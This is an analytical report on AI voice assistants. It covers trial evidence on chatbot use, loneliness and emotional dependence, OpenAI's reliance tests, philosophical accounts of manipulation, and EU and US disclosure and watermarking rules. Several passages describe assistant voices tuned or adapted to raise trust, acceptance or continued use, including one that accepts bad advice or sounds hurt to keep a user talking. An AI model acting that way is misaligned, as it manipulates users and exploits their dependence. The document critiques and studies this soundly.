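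The finding did not hold in the paper's revised version, slightly retitled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which reports no significant effects from the type of chatbot or task. People who chose to use their chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever type they had.

The March version already contained reasons for doubt. In one of its models, which accounted for each person's repeated answers, voice had no significant effect. Another table lists 4,896 degrees of freedom, or about five for each of the 981 participants. Degrees of freedom reflect how many independent observations an analysis assumes. Five answers from one person tend to resemble each other, so an analysis that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty in its results. Some of the differences that looked significant in March may therefore have been due to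 chance.

The null result makes a large average effect over a month unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one. With about 327 people for each type of chatbot, a simple comparison of two types has a margin of error of about 0.15 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for starting scores. The trial could also have missed a larger effect that takes more than a month to develop, and Phang and colleagues warn that 28 days may be too short. The largest age group was 31 to 40, so the result may not hold for teenagers.

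Another problem is that more than 60% of the recruits did not complete the study. If people left because the neutral voice bored them, for instance, those who stayed would be unusually keen on it and no longer comparable with the text users.

### Why comparing people at equal time of use can mislead

The researchers assigned each participant a voice or text version of ChatGPT, but participants decided how long to use it. People who spent ten hours with the voice version may differ from those who spent ten hours with the text version, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of voice.

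Comparing only people with the same daily use can make a chatbot's voice appear to reduce loneliness when it has no effect. In a hypothetical trial, half of the text group and half of the voice group are having a bad month and score 3 for loneliness, while everyone else scores 2. In the text group, only the unhappy people use the chatbot for 20 minutes a day. In the voice group, everyone does, because the voice is more fun. Among people with 20 minutes of daily use, text users average 3 and voice users 2.5, so the voice appears to reduce loneliness by half a point, although both groups average 2.5 overall. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial wouldn't help if the bad month began later.

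Controlling for usage time can also hide harm. An engaging voice might make people talk for longer, and longer use might make them more dependent. A comparison at equal usage time leaves out any dependence caused this way, which is the kind a company would cause by tuning its voice for continued use.

The engaging voice may have kept some people talking. The trial required 140 minutes of use over the month, and most participants aimed for roughly that, but a few went far beyond it. Among the tenth who used ChatGPT most, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic. But that tenth contains only about 98 people, an average of 11 for each of the nine conditions, so a few enthusiastic users could have made any condition the most common.

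The safest comparison is between everyone assigned to a voice and everyone assigned to text, however long they used the chatbot. This includes any effect that voice has by changing how long people use it. In this kind of comparison, assignment to a chatbot made no detectable difference.

### Time, trust and earlier dependence

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is clearer than any effect of the voice, but the cause of that link is uncertain. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.217 between time of use and change in socializing, so people who used ChatGPT more tended to end up socializing less. Time of use accounts for a little under 5% of the variation in that change (the square of the correlation).

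People who socialized less at the start also later used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). So heavy use may reduce contact with other people, people with little contact may turn to ChatGPT, or both. The trial can't separate these explanations because the researchers didn't randomize the amount of use.

In their revised paper, Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more, and were more socially attracted to it, had higher emotional dependence and problematic use. If trust causes dependence, a company that tunes a voice for trust could make users more dependent without intending to. But people may also trust a chatbot more because they depend on it, and lonely people may be quicker both to trust it and to depend on it. To test whether trust causes dependence, a trial would have to raise trust in one group and not in another.

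In the March analysis, among people who began with high emotional dependence or problematic use, both scores fell more with the engaging voice than with text. High scores usually drop on a second measurement even if nothing has changed, because some were high by chance. Phang and colleagues saw signs of this in all four outcomes. This drop should be about the same for voice and text users, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

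The timing of the first measurement might explain the result. By the end of week 1, some people with the engaging voice may have scored high because a talking chatbot was new and exciting, and their scores would fall as the novelty faded. Text was already familiar to most participants, so a high score in that group more likely came from a lasting habit. The result is therefore weak grounds for offering an engaging voice to people who are already dependent.

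### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice

Phang and colleagues analyzed ordinary ChatGPT use in late 2024 by having software classify more than 3 million conversations, so that nobody had to read them. They wrote 25 classifiers, each of which uses a language model to check for one sign of emotional involvement. One checks for pet names, such as "honey", in the assistant's replies, and others check for users expressing affection or seeking support.

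In a preliminary sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most of these signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. This is probably because people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak. In the trial, where the researchers decided who used voice, they found no clear evidence that voice users had more emotional conversations.

Signs of emotional conversation were also slightly more common in Standard Voice Mode, which reads a text model's answers aloud, than in the more lifelike Advanced Voice Mode. Phang and colleagues suggest that people were still getting used to the newer mode.

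The team then looked at heavy users, meaning anyone among the 1,000 most active users of Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day of the study. They showed every sign of emotional engagement more often than a random sample of voice users, and some signs, such as pet names, more than twice as often. But most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English showed most signs rarely or never. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

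Over the three-month study, emotional signs stayed level or became less frequent for most heavy users and increased for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether the increases were caused by ChatGPT or by events in those users' lives, such as a divorce or a bereavement.

More than 4,000 people also answered a survey, including 1,743 heavy users. Only a minority called ChatGPT a friend or found it more comfortable than talking face to face. Heavy users were slightly more likely to say these things, and they reported slightly more distress at the thought of a change in its voice or personality. The survey may have missed some of the most devoted users because it appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

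If attachment is concentrated in a small group, it will be hard to see in an average. Suppose a new voice raises emotional dependence by a full point on the five-point scale for 1% of users and has no effect on the rest. The average rises by 0.01 points, which a trial of 981 people has almost no chance of detecting. But 1% of the 150 million people who talk to ChatGPT each week is 1.5 million people. To notice the effect, a company would have to examine its heaviest users separately. Thumbs-up ratings wouldn't help, because people who are attached to a voice probably rate it highly.

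### Loneliness and chatbots in general

The trial had no group without AI and left the direction of the link with heavy use uncertain. Research on chatbots in general helps with both gaps. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

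This makes it less likely that ChatGPT is why the participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial became less lonely. They may have felt better for an unrelated reason, as people in month-long studies sometimes do. But the students typed rather than spoke, and they were at an age when a stranger on the same campus could become a friend. An older person who lives alone might benefit more from a chatbot, and perhaps even more from one that speaks.

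Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports work by Elizabeth Dunn and a colleague named Folk that found a link between isolation and chatbot use in both directions. People who felt emotionally isolated later used chatbots more for company, and people who used them more felt more isolated four months later. 404 Media describes what appears to be the same study as following more than 2,000 people for a year. Chatbot use did not predict a significant fall in how socially connected people felt, which tends to be more stable.

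If isolation leads people to use chatbots and chatbot use deepens isolation, the two could reinforce each other. A study that follows people over time provides better evidence of this than a single survey because it shows which change came first. It still can't rule out a third cause, such as an illness that keeps someone at home and gets worse over the year.

### OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance

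OpenAI now tests its models for emotional reliance, but it does so by examining their replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a set of difficult conversations for this purpose. A language model judges whether each reply breaks OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment, and the score is the share of replies that pass.

OpenAI gave a similar test to GPT-Live before its release, with recordings from people who had agreed to share their voice conversations.

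| New model | Score of the model it replaced | Score of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in ChatGPT, October 2025 | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| GPT-Live-1 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| GPT-Live-1 mini | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The October 2025 update cut the failure rate from about 49% to 2%. OpenAI built the test around conversations its earlier models had handled badly, so these rates are much higher than in everyday use. The voice models' test used different conversations, so their scores can't show that they are worse than GPT-5.

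GPT-Live-1 failed 18% of the time, up from 12% for its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI calls this a slight regression that is not statistically significant. With these failure rates, an ordinary comparison of two independent samples would reach significance at about 270 conversations per model, so the test was probably smaller than that, and a small test can easily miss a real decline. GPT-Live-1 did at least as well as Advanced Voice Mode on a second set of tests, which used artificial recordings of scenarios that OpenAI had written to be difficult.

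The graded replies are also only part of the system. OpenAI's human testers looked for emotional reliance as well, and before the release the company worked on the problems they found. Other software monitors live conversations and can interrupt GPT-Live, play a spoken safety message or end the call.

The test probably doesn't measure how the assistant sounds. OpenAI transcribes the user's recording, generates the model's reply and grades that reply, but doesn't describe grading the tone of voice. An assistant that tells a lonely user to call a friend would presumably pass even if it said so in a hurt voice that made the user want to stay.

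Even a test that graded tone would measure the assistant's behaviour, not the user's attachment, and the two were not closely related in the MIT and OpenAI trial. The engaging voice showed more signs of emotion, such as affection, than the neutral one, but its users did not become more emotional in return. Phang and colleagues found no significant evidence that users behaved differently with different personalities. The text chatbot showed more of these signs than either voice, so a developer who counted affectionate replies would have expected text users to have the most emotional conversations.

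In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI distinguishes tests of this kind from measurements of live use. The tests use conversations close to a worst case, often very long ones in which an earlier model has already behaved badly, to see whether a new model repeats the mistake. Measurements of live use can show how common a problem is and whether users' behaviour is changing.

Users who prefer a particular voice may have been more dependent to begin with, so a link between the voice and dependence doesn't show that the voice caused it. A developer could test this by randomly assigning voices to consenting participants, following them for several months, and recruiting enough heavy users to analyse separately. Some participants could switch to a plainer voice partway through. If they missed the old voice but were otherwise fine, that would be a preference, whereas distress or an inability to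 cut down their use would be closer to dependence.

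## Whether tuning a voice for trust is manipulation

A company could know exactly how much a warm voice raises its users' trust without knowing whether it is right to use that voice. A common complaint is that such tuning is manipulative, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. They usually contrast it with two kinds of influence that are easier to recognize: rational persuasion, which gives people reasons and leaves the choice to them, and coercion, which takes away every acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) surveys attempts to define manipulation, and some of the leading definitions lead to different conclusions about whether tuning a voice is manipulative.

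### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they apply this idea to computers and define online manipulation as covertly influencing decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people make them.

An influence can be open even if people don't know exactly how it works. A smoker who sees a diseased lung on a cigarette packet can guess that the government wants to discourage smoking, without knowing anything about the psychology of disgust. But if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would be hidden. Similarly, people can guess that a company picked a pleasant voice for its assistant, but they are much less likely to guess that the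 voice became gentler last week because they buy more when it is gentle.

The usual objection is that people often manipulate each other openly. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows an example in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. The guilt trip is obvious, but she still cancels her visit. Klenk also imagines an online marketer who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

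Klenk adds that if manipulation must be hidden, an influence stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices it. Whether a car salesperson manipulated a buyer would then depend on how alert the buyer was, and policymakers might try to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that someone who recognizes a guilt trip can weigh it like any other consideration, so the decision is still their own.

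### Bypassing or subverting reason

Other philosophers define manipulation by its effect on a person's reasoning. On a strict definition, manipulation bypasses reasoning altogether, as people once feared subliminal advertising would. Hardly any voice could do this, because a user who hears a gentle voice recommend a savings account still thinks about the account. A looser definition counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, which is too broad. People who dress up for a job interview want to make a good impression that their clothes hardly justify, but few would call them manipulative.

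Massimo Renzo's account avoids both extremes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. As a result, people either do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. They still reason, and the manipulator uses that reasoning. For example, a user might think, "This adviser sounds sure, and people who sound sure usually know their subject." That is a sensible inference about people, but a developer can make an assistant sound sure whatever advice it gives.

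"Reasons" can mean several things, such as what is actually best for someone, what seems best given their beliefs, or what morality requires. It's hard to tell whether a voice has interfered with someone's response to their reasons until we know which kind counts.

### Faulty beliefs and emotions

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and people should pay most attention to what matters most for their choice. He defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone fall short of these ideals. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it.

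A calm voice that convinces users an assistant is reliable gives them a faulty belief only if the assistant is unreliable. Philosophers who explain manipulation in terms of faulty mental states disagree about whose standard applies. In Noggle's 1996 version, manipulators try to cause a state of mind that they themselves consider faulty, while other philosophers look at whether the state really is faulty. A company that sincerely overestimates its assistant could therefore be manipulating its users by the objective standard but not by Noggle's.

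Nagging, emotional blackmail and charm offensives are harder to explain, because they don't seem to trick people into anything. Charm offensives are a particular problem here because a voice tuned for trust is a lot like one. In 2025 Noggle broadened the account, arguing that manipulation works by causing mistakes, which include acting against one's better judgement. Someone who knows they should go to bed but keeps talking because the assistant sounded hurt would be making this kind of mistake. But pressure may not always work this way. A parent who gives in to nagging may have reasonably decided that peace and quiet is worth the price of a toy.

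### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own definition concerns the manipulator's attitude. Someone acts manipulatively if they meet two conditions:

1. They aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. They disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk originally called this attitude carelessness but now calls it indifference. Klenk explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan with great care.

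A manipulator in this sense may care a lot about whether good reasons exist. Parents who pretend that a spoonful of peas is an aeroplane know that peas are healthy, but the aeroplane doesn't show the child why. A company may be certain that its medication reminders are correct, but it would still be manipulating people if it chose the reminders' voice only because people obey that voice.

This definition covers a lot of ordinary behavior, including much of parenting and probably wearing a suit to an interview. Klenk accepts this, treats "manipulation" as a morally neutral word, and suspects that manipulation is often permissible. But people who call a voice manipulative usually mean it as a criticism. If Klenk's definition is right, they still have to explain what is wrong with this particular manipulation.

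### Five voices

The differences between these accounts are easier to see in particular cases. Suppose a company is considering five voices for an assistant that gives advice on shopping and health. The table shows which voices would be manipulative under each account.

| Voice | Hidden influence | Subverted reasoning | Faulty mental states | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer, for noisy rooms | No | No | No | No |
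| One warm voice for everyone | Probably not | Unclear | If it raises trust too far | If the company looked only at trust scores |
| Picked by the user | Not unless the menu has a hidden purpose | Usually not | Usually not | If the menu exists only to raise acceptance |
| Adapted to whatever makes this user accept advice | Yes | Yes | When the advice is bad | Yes |
| Matched to the user's own timbre | Yes, if users don't know | Yes | Probably | Yes |

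**A clearer voice** helps people hear the assistant's reasons, so no account counts it as manipulation. But clarity can be misused, as the meal experiment by Dubiel and colleagues suggests. For example, a shopping assistant could read its own brand's products clearly and mumble the others.

Most people can guess that a company wants its assistant to sound nice, and OpenAI has published that it wants a voice that "inspires trust". For Klenk, whether the voice is manipulative depends on why the company chose it. A company that chose a warm voice because people followed explanations better in it would not be indifferent to their reasons, while a company that looked only at trust ratings would be. Two companies could therefore release identical voices and only one of them would be manipulative. Similarly, the same false sentence can be a lie from one person and an honest mistake from another.

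Pias and colleagues recommend letting people customize an assistant's tone, age and gender, partly because this could make shoppers more comfortable and engaged. They also want designers to disclose any persuasive intent and put users' welfare first. Otherwise, a choice of voices could be one more way to increase sales, especially if every voice offered had already passed the same test for trust.

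The accounts of manipulation come closest to agreeing that a voice is manipulative when it adapts to the user. Only the faulty-states account leaves room for an exception, because a user who accepts good advice may end up with a true belief. But a system rewarded only for acceptance is also rewarded when users accept bad advice. *The Voice* (Feldman, 2024) compares adaptive voice technology to the science-fiction novel *Dune*, in which a secretive sisterhood controls people through subtle changes in pitch and rhythm, and warns that generative AI makes individualized influence possible on an industrial scale.

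Hyun thinks a voice like the user's own may gain trust by suggesting that the speaker belongs to the user's group. If so, the user is responding to a membership that doesn't exist. On Noggle's account, the reaction would then be faulty even if the advice were good.

The accounts differ on what would make a manipulative voice acceptable. Under the hidden-influence account, a company could stop manipulating people by telling them plainly what the voice does. Under Noggle's, it could do so by making the assistant reliable enough to deserve the extra trust. Klenk would consider neither enough if the company still didn't care whether the voice showed people a reason to follow the advice.

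We may not need to settle which definition is correct. Anne Barnhill argues that, in applied ethics, it is often more useful to identify the feature that makes people complain of manipulation and ask whether that feature is a problem. A voice that secretly adapts to increase sales is worrying because users don't know it is adapting and because the adaptation works just as well when the advice is bad. Both objections remain even if philosophers decide that this isn't manipulation.

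### When an algorithm picks the voice

All of these accounts were written mainly with human manipulators in mind, but an A/B test can select a voice that exploits a weakness without anyone intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an algorithm that selects an interface this way could easily settle on methods we would call manipulative if a person had picked them.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think that manipulation has to be intentional, so their account does not easily cover a system whose voice influences users without anyone intending it to. Some philosophers say that such systems manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence is similar to manipulation. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* instead considers influence that is non-accidental, even if nobody intended it. A voice's effect on acceptance is non-accidental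 if the voice is in use because it raised acceptance.

We could also blame the designers for carelessness, which seems right for a voice chosen by A/B testing. The company decided to measure how often users accepted advice, and before releasing the winning voice it could have tested whether users also accepted bad advice from it. If it didn't, it is a weak excuse that no employee wanted to mislead anyone.

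### When manipulation is wrong

A company may sometimes be justified in using a manipulative voice. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. Many people would think the friend did the right thing, while wishing that honest persuasion had been enough. Philosophers call such an act pro tanto wrong, which means that other considerations can outweigh what is wrong with it. An assistant that exaggerated its alarm to get a sleepy person out of a burning building might be another example.

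In other situations, manipulation may not be wrong. People expect actors to play on their emotions and footballers to disguise where they will pass. Patricia Greenspan has argued that the rules depend on the relationship. People may not know which rules apply to an assistant. Michael Twidale of the University of Illinois says in *Dark Patterned Voices Manipulate Users*, published in Communications of the ACM, that people expect someone to sell them things on a commercial site but may not be on their guard in other apps. An assistant may help with homework and then recommend a laptop in the same voice.

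*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that someone can be manipulated and still have full autonomy, the ability to run one's own life. It therefore disputes the common view that manipulation is wrong because it takes autonomy away. If so, experiments would be needed to establish whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. The trials of voices so far have measured trust, choices and dependence, but not autonomy.

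### Should machines sound robotic?

In the online discussion after the Sky dispute, one person argued that machines should sound robotic because people can't help treating something that seems human as a human, even if they think they can. Between people, that tendency usually works well enough. Most people aren't psychopaths, and human suspicion evolved alongside human deception, so people have some defence against each other's tricks.

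A human voice encourages people to give a machine the kind of trust that only makes sense for a person, even though an AI works for the company that sells it and can deceive in ways that people have no instincts for. If so, the problem starts with the voice, before the assistant gives any advice. One writer concluded that making machines seem human is unethical and should be illegal wherever it can be clearly identified.

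Schmitt's work on lifelike voices supports the first step, since she also thinks people apply habits from dealing with humans to machines. But people have habits of suspicion too. In the shopping experiment by Pias and colleagues, an enthusiastic voice made one participant suspicious, while others found a neutral voice unbiased. A robotic voice might likewise seem objective, so people could trust it too much.

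No voice is neutral, and a robotic voice may also have drawbacks. Pias and colleagues point out that hands-free assistants are especially useful to older people and people with disabilities or visual impairments. A voice that is tiring or hard to follow is a bigger problem for someone who relies on speech for several hours a day.

The fact that every voice influences people doesn't justify a company in picking the most persuasive one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of reasoning with an example. A man on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make him miss an interview. Similarly, a company whose assistant's voice will inevitably influence people can still choose that voice for other reasons.

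The argument for robotic voices therefore applies more strongly to some human features than to others. A breath suggests lungs, and a hurt tone suggests feelings that the assistant may not have. A developer could leave these out and still make the voice clear and pleasant. The argument would justify making the voice more robotic than that only if a voice without these features still led people to trust the assistant as they would a person.

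### Should users have any voice they want?

Another participant in the same discussion said Zvi Mowshowitz holds almost the opposite view, that it is acceptable for OpenAI to give people the most compelling voices it can if people want them. This view has considerable merit. Adults choose novels, radio presenters and friends partly for how they affect them, without having to justify it. People's tastes in voices also vary widely, as Bruder and colleagues found, so no company or regulator could pick one voice that suits everybody.

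People sometimes want to be manipulated. Feldman, who worries about persuasive voices, admits that nobody watching *Henry V* wants a warning that the king's speech is playing on their emotions. The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed testing for manipulation by asking whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the will of the people it affects. At first sight, a voice that someone asked for is neither deceptive nor against their will.

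The best reply is that users can consent to a voice without consenting to its effects. One of Google's ready-made voices is labeled "Knowledgeable". Choosing it makes the assistant sound knowledgeable but doesn't improve its answers. The user may enjoy the voice without realizing that they have stopped checking what the assistant tells them. The audience at *Henry V* is in a better position, because they know what the speech is for and nobody asks them for payment details afterward.

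Consent can also depend on what the voice is used for. Someone who chooses a soothing voice for bedtime stories has not obviously agreed to hear loan offers in that voice. Medical ethicists commonly hold that manipulation can make a patient's consent invalid. By the same reasoning, a company can't rely on a user's choice of voice as consent if it presented that choice manipulatively.

A defender of free choice could answer that nobody agrees to all the effects of a choice. People make friends without knowing all the ways those friends will change them. This is a fair point, and requiring consent to every effect would make it impossible to choose a voice at all. But a company sometimes knows much more about the effects than its users do. If it recommends a voice because people in its tests accepted more offers from that voice, users need to know about the tests to make an informed choice.

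### Should a voice raise only deserved trust?

A more moderate position is that a company may raise trust in its assistant, but only as far as the assistant deserves. The company could use a human-sounding or popular voice, provided that people didn't end up relying on the assistant too much. Smit Desai, a researcher at Northeastern University, raised a similar concern when he told Communications of the ACM that vocal cues can miscalibrate trust. For instance, people may trust an assistant because they feel emotionally connected to it rather than because they are confident in what it can do. In his example, a voice assistant that plays a doctor could seem intelligent and give wrong information to people who trust it.

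The main attraction of this position is that it treats too little trust as just as serious a problem as too much. A pleasant voice could help people follow accurate advice, such as a warning not to combine two medicines. Under the other two positions, the company would have to keep the voice robotic or wait for the user to choose a more pleasant one.

A practical difficulty is that a voice affects trust in everything the assistant says, including its answers on subjects it is bad at. One solution would be for the assistant to sound sure when it is likely to be right and hesitant when it is guessing. The voice would then give people a reason to rely on an answer or to check it, which would also meet Klenk's objection.

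Listeners might not understand the hesitation, though. In the Mandarin experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an uncertain voice lowered trust in one task but slightly raised it in another. Developers would also need a way to tell when the assistant is likely to be wrong.

A deeper objection is that people can have the right amount of trust for the wrong reason. In Renzo's view, getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason can still be manipulation. It can also cause practical problems. Suppose users trust an accurate assistant because it sounds kind, and an update then makes it less accurate. It still sounds kind, so their trust may not fall, and a voice that was harmless before the update could now mislead them.

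Much of our trust in human experts is no better founded than trust based on a voice. Most patients can't assess a doctor's knowledge, so they go partly by the doctor's manner, and if a kind manner gets them to take the right pills, they have little reason to object. But patients can usually count on exams, licences and other doctors to catch an incompetent doctor who has a good manner. Using a voice to raise trust in an assistant to the level it deserves is easiest to defend when someone similarly keeps checking what that level is. The company has the data to compare users' trust with the assistant's accuracy, but it also earns more when users trust the assistant too much.

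A trustworthy assistant needs to be more than accurate. A shopping assistant could state every fact about a kettle correctly but never mention a cheaper one that is just as good, because the company that runs the assistant would earn nothing from the sale. It would score perfectly on a test of factual accuracy, but customers would have good reason to trust it less.

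## Rules that make a voice disclose that it is artificial

The mildest response to trust-optimized voices is to allow them but require companies to tell people something about them. For the shopping assistant that recommends one kettle and never mentions a cheaper one, the company could disclose several different things.

| What the company discloses | Example | Does current law require it? |
|---|---|---|
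| The voice is artificial | "I'm an AI assistant." | In the EU, usually; in the US, in some states and for some products |
| Someone pays for the recommendation | "The kettle's maker pays us when you buy it." | Mostly, under general consumer law |
| The voice adapts to the listener | "I'm speaking gently because you sound tired." | In the EU, in part |
| What the company optimized the voice for | "We chose this voice because customers accepted more of its offers." | Not under the EU's AI Act or the US laws below |

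Older rules cover paid promotion. EU consumer law and the US Federal Trade Commission both treat advertising disguised as independent advice as deceptive, whether a person or a machine delivers it. The newer AI laws deal mainly with whether the voice is artificial, and a customer who learns that it is still doesn't know why it sounds so trustworthy.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The broadest duty to disclose, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers (companies that offer an AI system under their own name) to design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the interaction. This covers voice assistants, automated phone lines and AI companions, including those that foreign companies offer in the EU. The only exceptions are some police uses and cases where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant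 and circumspect person that they are dealing with AI.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat a human-sounding voice as a reason to think that people may not realize they are talking to an AI. Companies can use the exception to disclosure for obvious cases only if almost no doubt remains, and not if children or other vulnerable people may use the product and find it less obvious. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but national authorities will probably follow them.

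For voice products, the Commission recommends a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A special tone alone isn't enough, nor is a vague reference to an "assistant". One notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people may become attached, as with AI companions, or where a misunderstanding could be harmful, as with financial or health advice. The system must also say it is an AI whenever someone asks. If an AI agent phones a restaurant for a customer, it must also say whom it is acting for. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although smaller companies face the lower of the two.

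The Commission says one purpose of the notice is calibrated trust, which should help people avoid relying on AI too much. But an assistant that is right 99% of the time gives the same notice as one that is right 60% of the time. The notice may make people more cautious about both, but it can't help them tell which is more accurate.

Article 50 also applies to some adaptive voices. Companies that use emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, must tell the people exposed to it. Hume's interface, which estimates users' feelings from their voices, seems to fit this definition. Google's affective dialog is harder to classify because a model can respond to a tone of voice without labelling the emotion.

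Even where the duty applies, the company only has to disclose that the system is operating. The AI Act itself doesn't require it to explain why. A user could therefore learn that software is detecting their mood without learning that the voice becomes gentler when they sound sad. The duty doesn't apply if the voice adapts to the user's past purchases instead, because those aren't biometric data. Article 50 also covers systems that use biometric data to sort people by age or gender, but it might not cover choosing a voice close to the user's own timbre, since a system can measure how similar two voices are without putting anyone in a category.

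The European Union's AI Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which imposes stricter duties than disclosure. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, but did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

Article 50 does not require a company to disclose what it optimized a voice for. EU law already requires online platforms to explain the main factors that determine what people see in social media feeds and similar services. A voice assistant's maker could similarly explain in a sentence or two why it picked a voice, for instance for clarity in noisy rooms or for higher sales.

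### Disclosure laws in the United States

American rules are narrower, and they depend on the state and the product.

| Rule | Who it covers | What people must hear or read, and when |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law, in force since July 2019 | People who use online bots to deceive Californians about what they are, in order to sell something or influence a vote | That the account is a bot; disclosing this clearly avoids liability |
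| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | That the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person could take it for a human; known minors must always be told, with reminders at least every three hours |
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | That the user isn't communicating with a human, at the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation |
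| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruling of February 2024 | Businesses and others that make calls with AI-generated voices | Who is responsible for the call, at the start |

California's bot law applies only when someone uses a bot with intent to mislead, so it hardly affects how a company designs the voice of an assistant it openly sells as AI. The law also defines bots as online accounts, which makes it a poor fit for phone calls.

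SB 243 applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service and smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to produce an emotional response. A more expressive voice could therefore bring a smart speaker under the law, even if its answers stayed the same. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

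New York's law covers adults as well as minors, and operators can give the notice aloud or in writing. Few people will get the three-hour reminder, since most participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day. It would mostly reach very heavy users, who are most likely to show signs of attachment but have probably known for months that they are talking to a machine.

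The FCC's ruling extends a 1991 law on telephone calls with "artificial or prerecorded" voices to voices generated by AI. Callers generally need prior consent from the person they call, and telemarketers must also offer a way to opt out of further calls. The ruling does not require callers to say that the voice is AI-generated, though the FCC proposed such a requirement later in 2024. The ruling covers only calls that a business makes, so it does not apply when a diner calls a restaurant and reaches Yelp's assistant.

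### Watermarks in GPT-Live audio

Companies can also put the disclosure into the sound itself. On 31 July 2026 OpenAI began adding SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to supported GPT-Live audio. People can check an audio file with OpenAI's public verification tool, and organizations can build the same check into their own software.

A basic audio watermark is a random-looking pattern of tiny changes, much too quiet to hear. A detector that knows the pattern multiplies it by the recording, sample by sample, and adds up the results. In unmarked speech, the positive and negative results mostly cancel out, while in marked speech a small surplus builds up. If the speech behaves roughly like random noise, the size of the surplus in standard deviations is

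z = ε × √N

Here *ε* is the strength of the watermark relative to the speech, and *N* is the number of samples. If the watermark is a hundredth as strong as the speech and the recording has 24,000 samples per second, one second of audio gives a *z* of about 1.5, which could easily be chance. Ten seconds give 4.9, which chance would produce in fewer than one in a million recordings. SynthID is more sophisticated, but it also relies on software to detect a watermark that people can't hear.

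A listener therefore can't recognize a watermark without a detector. Someone who receives a suspicious call would have to record it and run the recording through the tool, probably after the call had ended. A positive result would show that the audio came from OpenAI's system, but a negative one wouldn't show that the caller was human, because the voice could come from another company or from software without a watermark. The Commission accepts that watermarks alone don't satisfy the duty to inform people at the start of a conversation.

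Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can recognize them. The Digital Omnibus gave systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply, so OpenAI could probably have waited four more months. Live audio may go unmarked if marking isn't technically feasible, nobody records or shares it, and users know that it is AI-generated.

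*EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, summarizes a voluntary code that about 190 organizations had signed by the end of July. Signatories must generally combine at least two kinds of marking, such as a watermark and digitally signed information attached to the file. They must also offer a detector, usually for free, and by 2 February 2027 people should be able to check a recording without trying each company's detector. A phone could then, in principle, check a call automatically and show a warning. Until someone builds that, the watermark mostly helps journalists, researchers and investigators who examine recordings afterwards.

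### Making AI voices sound robotic

Listeners could recognize an audible mark without a detector. In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, published in early 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan propose that all talking AIs use a ring modulator. This effect gave the Daleks, the robotic villains of the television series *Doctor Who*, their harsh voices in the 1960s. Spoken or written labels don't suit every kind of audio, and Schneier and Raghavan want a signal that works in any language and in a clip only a second long.

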